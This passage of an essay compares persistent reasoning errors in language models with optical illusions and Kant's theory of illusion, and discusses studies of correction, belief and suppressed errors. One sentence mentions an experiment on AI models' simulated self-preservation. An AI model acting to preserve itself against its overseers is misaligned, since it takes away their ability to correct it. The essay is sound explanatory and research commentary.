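Whether better first answers count as success depends on the purpose of the training. If a developer wants a model to revise well, they are a distraction, and training for them can even make revision worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model on single attempts only, its first answers were the best of all, at 61.8%, but revising them reduced accuracy to 59.4%. Better first answers to new problems matter more to a developer who wants an error gone from every conversation, because a model that corrects its mistake on the second attempt still makes it on the first.

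## Whether the idea of a persistent illusion fits language models

A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows that they are equal but still sees one as longer. A user's correction may affect a language model in a similar way, changing its answer without removing the tendency to get it wrong. That tendency comes from training and is stored in the weights, which a conversation cannot change. If a user explains that a disease is rare, the model may stop giving 90% as the probability that a patient has it, but the same tendency will be present at the start of every new conversation.

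### What the comparison predicts

An error that returns in a new conversation is little evidence of a persistent illusion. A person with an illusion knows the truth while the false appearance lasts. A model that has lost the correction is more like someone with amnesia who measures the lines in an optical illusion, forgets the result and is fooled again.

A more useful prediction from the comparison is that the old inference should keep affecting the model's work while the correction is still in the context, for instance on new problems that tend to produce the same mistake. The nearest evidence is that models' answers can retain traces of an interpretation the user has ruled out, and that models do worse after a piecemeal conversation even when its last message restates everything. But those cases involved guesses about what a user wanted, not a wrong inference that a certain kind of problem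 tends to produce. There is still no direct test, which would pose a problem about a second disease after the correction.

If training can cover up a tendency without removing it, a model might solve a famous problem but still make the mistake it tests for on other problems. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev chose the right answer in all 500 runs of the original Linda problem and the wrong answer in all 500 runs of an edited version with the same structure. On average, it gave the right answer a probability of about 90% in the original and 2.5% in the edited version. Because the 500 edited runs all used the same problem, they show how firmly Jev gives one answer but don't measure how often it makes this kind of mistake.

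Models can also make the opposite mistake with familiar pictures. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, showed models that accept images classic illusions and then versions altered to change the true answer, such as lines that really did differ in length. GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the originals and 4.5% of the altered versions. To be right, it had to answer two opposite questions correctly (are the lines the same, and are they different). Random answers would have scored 25%, so GPT-5 was not guessing. It mostly gave the answer that is right for the famous figure, although people could easily see the change.

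Accuracy also dropped, from 96.6% to 52.2%, on matched pictures without the misleading parts, so part of the fall came from trouble seeing the differences. The cause also seems to vary between models. Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's mistakes to memory, and those of some Qwen models to limits in how they process images.

Jev and GPT-5 may each have learned the answer to a well-known test question without learning the rule that makes it right. If so, they differ from a person with an illusion, such as Gould, who felt drawn to the wrong answer in the Linda problem but knew the rule and could have applied it to a description of anyone else.

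### Errors that come from the training data

Kant thought that transcendental illusion was unavoidable because it comes from a demand built into reasoning. A model's error may instead come from its training text. People neglect base rates in some of what they write, and a model could pick up the mistake from that text as it might pick up a common misspelling. A model trained on different text might not make the mistake.

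One reply is that different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

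Some of this agreement may have ordinary causes. Question writers often make one wrong option more tempting than the others. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, which the scorer will count as a shared error.

Models from different companies also learn from much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four families of models made errors about 300 writing systems in almost the same directions, and attributed this to the web text they share. Such agreement therefore cannot show that an error comes from anything like a demand of reasoning.

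Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own example dialogues and on each other's. Across 32 biases, models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared only the dialogues. This supports the idea that pretraining fixes a tendency and fine-tuning changes how it shows. But the published versions of the two models leaned in opposite directions on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers chose this measure because the models differed on it. On a related measure, both models leaned the same way. Still, if a bias can change direction between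 models, it is not one that every reasoner must have.

Errors that a model could not have learned from web text are better evidence. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes small models trained on artificial mathematics problems. Many of their mistakes were systematic, such as treating a quantity as necessary, or as ready to calculate, when it was not. Researchers could detect some of these mistakes in the activations before the model wrote its first step. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also calculated quantities they didn't need.

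The training task is one possible source of a persistent illusion. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that because models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, this habit influences them even when they solve mathematics problems. The paper compares it to the human taste for sugar and fat, which does harm where such food is plentiful. This is the closest parallel to Kant's account, because a built-in demand, though usually helpful, leads to errors when it is misapplied.

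The parallel with Kant is still loose, because his illusions concern questions that no experience could settle, whereas a model's answers can be checked against an answer key. Optical illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines are a better comparison because they need a stable source, but not one in reason itself. The objection about training data therefore weakens the comparison with Kant but not the one with optical illusions.

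### Appearance, judgement and belief

Even that comparison requires a difference between how things appear to a model and what it judges to be true. To look for this difference, Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and showed them to two Claude models, each with and without reasoning. The models gave the illusory answer 0.4% to 13% of the time when asked a factual question, such as which of two lines was *actually* longer, and 71% to 89% of the time when told the correct answer and asked how the picture *looked*.

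The second question had the form "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?", which prompts the model to name a line. Watanabe therefore also drew versions with the misleading parts changed so that the illusion favoured the other side, and counted only answers that named a side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning named the side favoured by the illusion in 85% of these answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning did so in 55%, which is close to chance.

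Sonnet answers like Kant's undeceived astronomer, and its answers contain no error, since the line does look longer to people. But someone blind from birth who had read about the Müller-Lyer figure could give the same two answers if told which way the arrowheads pointed. Watanabe grants that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. Some of the models' answers suggest this, since they said that two patterns moved or shimmered in at least 94% of cases even after Watanabe had removed the feature that makes people see movement. A better test would use an illusion that no training text describes.

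Philosophers also dispute whether models judge anything. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they write. If that is right, a model's wrong answer is not a false judgement, and it makes no sense to ask whether an appearance persists alongside a true judgement. The evidence from probes counts against this view, but not decisively.

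Daniel Dennett's standard for belief is easier to meet. He held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs is a good way to predict what it will do. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he recalls a programmer complaining that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained no explicit rule to do so. On this view, a model could believe something false even if researchers found no single place where it stored the falsehood.

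Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn a criterion of this kind into a measurement. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether patients should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief about a case, and that for a yes-or-no decision

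log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

Here a sets how readily the model says yes to that question, and b sets how strongly its answer depends on z. The value of z was estimated from some of a model's answers and used to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

These measurements are evidence that the most capable models act as if they have beliefs, at least about cases like these. They are weaker evidence about illusions, because the cases were not designed to contain a tempting wrong answer. Adding a second number did not improve the predictions, so there was no sign of an appearance competing with a judgement. The same method could be applied to base-rate problems after a correction. If predicting the model's answers required two numbers, one close to the right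 answer and one close to the old mistake, that would support the comparison with illusions.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a model's internal state is belief-like if it is generally accurate, coherent across related claims, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. The last condition suggests how an appearance might differ from a belief. If later layers always overrode an answer of 80% for the second disease, the model would represent that answer but not use it in its reply.

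Researchers can identify a suppressed error without accepting any of these views. They do not have to decide whether the model believed its conclusion, or how anything appeared to it, to show that a wrong inference returns when conditions change.

### When restraint counts as correction

People may also suppress old errors. Physicists with doctorates hesitate over statements that conflict with naive ideas about physics, but we still consider them to have learned physics. If experts are competent partly because they suppress wrong ideas, it would be unfair to say that a model has not corrected an error just because it still has some tendency to make it. The evidence that experts work this way is weak, but we can still ask when suppressing an error should count as correcting it.

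On a *functional* view, an error is corrected if the model no longer makes it within the stated scope, even on transfer tests. On a *structural* view, whatever produced the error must also be gone. Suppose a woman who learned to drive in London moves to Paris and keeps to the right for twenty years, but would swerve left in an emergency. On the functional view she has corrected her habit for ordinary driving, while on the structural view she has only suppressed it.

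Anyone with access to a model's answers can apply the functional standard, but they have to say how reliable the restraint must be. If it fails on 1% of problems, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 problems is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This may be good enough for a student but not for software that answers a million medical questions.

The functional standard can also miss errors, because testers can only check conditions they have thought of. A driving test, for example, doesn't usually include an emergency. Structural evidence can suggest where to look. When Lee, Bai and colleagues found that training had left the weights behind GPT-2's toxic writing almost unchanged, they could work out which small change would bring the writing back.

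The best reason to care about structure is therefore that it helps predict behaviour in untested conditions. If no relevant condition could bring the error back, there is little reason to deny that it has been corrected. Which conditions are relevant depends on the person. A developer who publishes a model's weights, unlike someone using a chatbot, has to consider what happens when other people retrain it.

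Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take a much stronger structural view in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. Drawing on Martin Heidegger's philosophy, they argue that false answers follow from the basic design of language models and that added safeguards "can mask but never resolve" the problem. In their example, a user asks how Galileo influenced Aristotle, who lived many centuries earlier. A model may describe such an influence in detail, though it often gives the right dates when asked for them directly.

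They concede that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to a filter that masks an unchanged fault. This claim is hard to test because any success can be attributed to masking. They also say that a model cannot abstain. A model does have to produce words, but those words can be "I don't know". When the user allowed it to decline, Qwen2.5-7B declined most of the trivia questions it had repeatedly got wrong. Their experiment on twelve models concerned simulated self-preservation, so they argue for the claim about masking without measuring it.

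Šekrst (2026) argues in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that models lack understanding. A student fits a mistake into a wider grasp of the subject, she says, while a model's corrections are closer to adjusting the parameters of a formula. But this describes how the change happens rather than what it achieves. Human learning also involves small physical changes, in the connections between brain cells, and a correction in an ordinary conversation does not adjust a model's parameters at all. Her contrast does suggest a test, because a learner who has grasped the principle should be able to solve a new problem.

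### Papers that apply Kant to language models

Most papers that apply Kant to language models use parts of his philosophy other than his theory of illusion. *UPAR* (2023), for example, presents a prompting method inspired by his account of the mind's faculties.

*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) comes closest to addressing persistent error. A false fixed point is a wrong answer that is confident, coherent and stable when the input changes slightly. Okutomi borrows Kant's idea that reason should check its own right to judge, and calls this "an engineering analogy". From the analogy, Okutomi derives a gate that makes a model check whether the question can be answered and whether it is sure enough before it commits to an answer.

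To find out whether confident errors are unusually fragile, Okutomi added small random changes to the numbers that represent a question and measured how far the model's activations moved:

S = (size of the change in the activations) / (size of the change in the input)

In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, S was between 0.4% and 6.1% higher for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones. Okutomi treated the difference as negligible in two of the models, and the result for the third was inconclusive. The paper suggests that the answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and the activations from the three models. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about those models' own errors, since they may have got different questions wrong.

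The astronomer's illusion is persistent because it survives an argument against it. Okutomi tested a different kind of stability, whether activations stay steady when the input is slightly blurred. An answer could stay the same under random noise and still change as soon as a user explained the mistake.

The gate suppressed errors more than it corrected them. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer 532 yes-or-no questions, it was right on 63.9% and confidently wrong on 21.1%. When it could criticise its answer and decline, it was confidently wrong on 6.4% but right on only 38.5%. A stricter gate, tested on 335 of the questions, cut confident errors to 1.5%. The answers it let through were right 49.7% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 63.3% on the same questions with no gate. A version that answered 13% of the questions was right on 80% of those. Okutomi says that these results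 do not isolate the effect of anything specifically Kantian, and building the gate requires no knowledge of Kant.

Fazi's *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025) presents an argument but no measurements. Kant held that the mind makes experience possible by combining many representations into a unity, a process he called synthesis. Fazi argues that language models also combine representations into unified wholes, and that their output is therefore real language, not an imitation. She does not claim that models copy human thinking, and she rejects "computational Kantianism", which treats Kant's categories as operations a computer could carry out.

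Fazi's argument is about how models produce language, not why they make mistakes, so it neither supports nor undermines the comparison with illusions. It is closer to Kant's criticism of the argument for a simple soul, in which he denied that the unity of a thought proves that the thinker has no parts. Fazi says that the unity in a language model belongs to a structure rather than a self, so a coherent reply written in the first person would not show a single "I" behind it.
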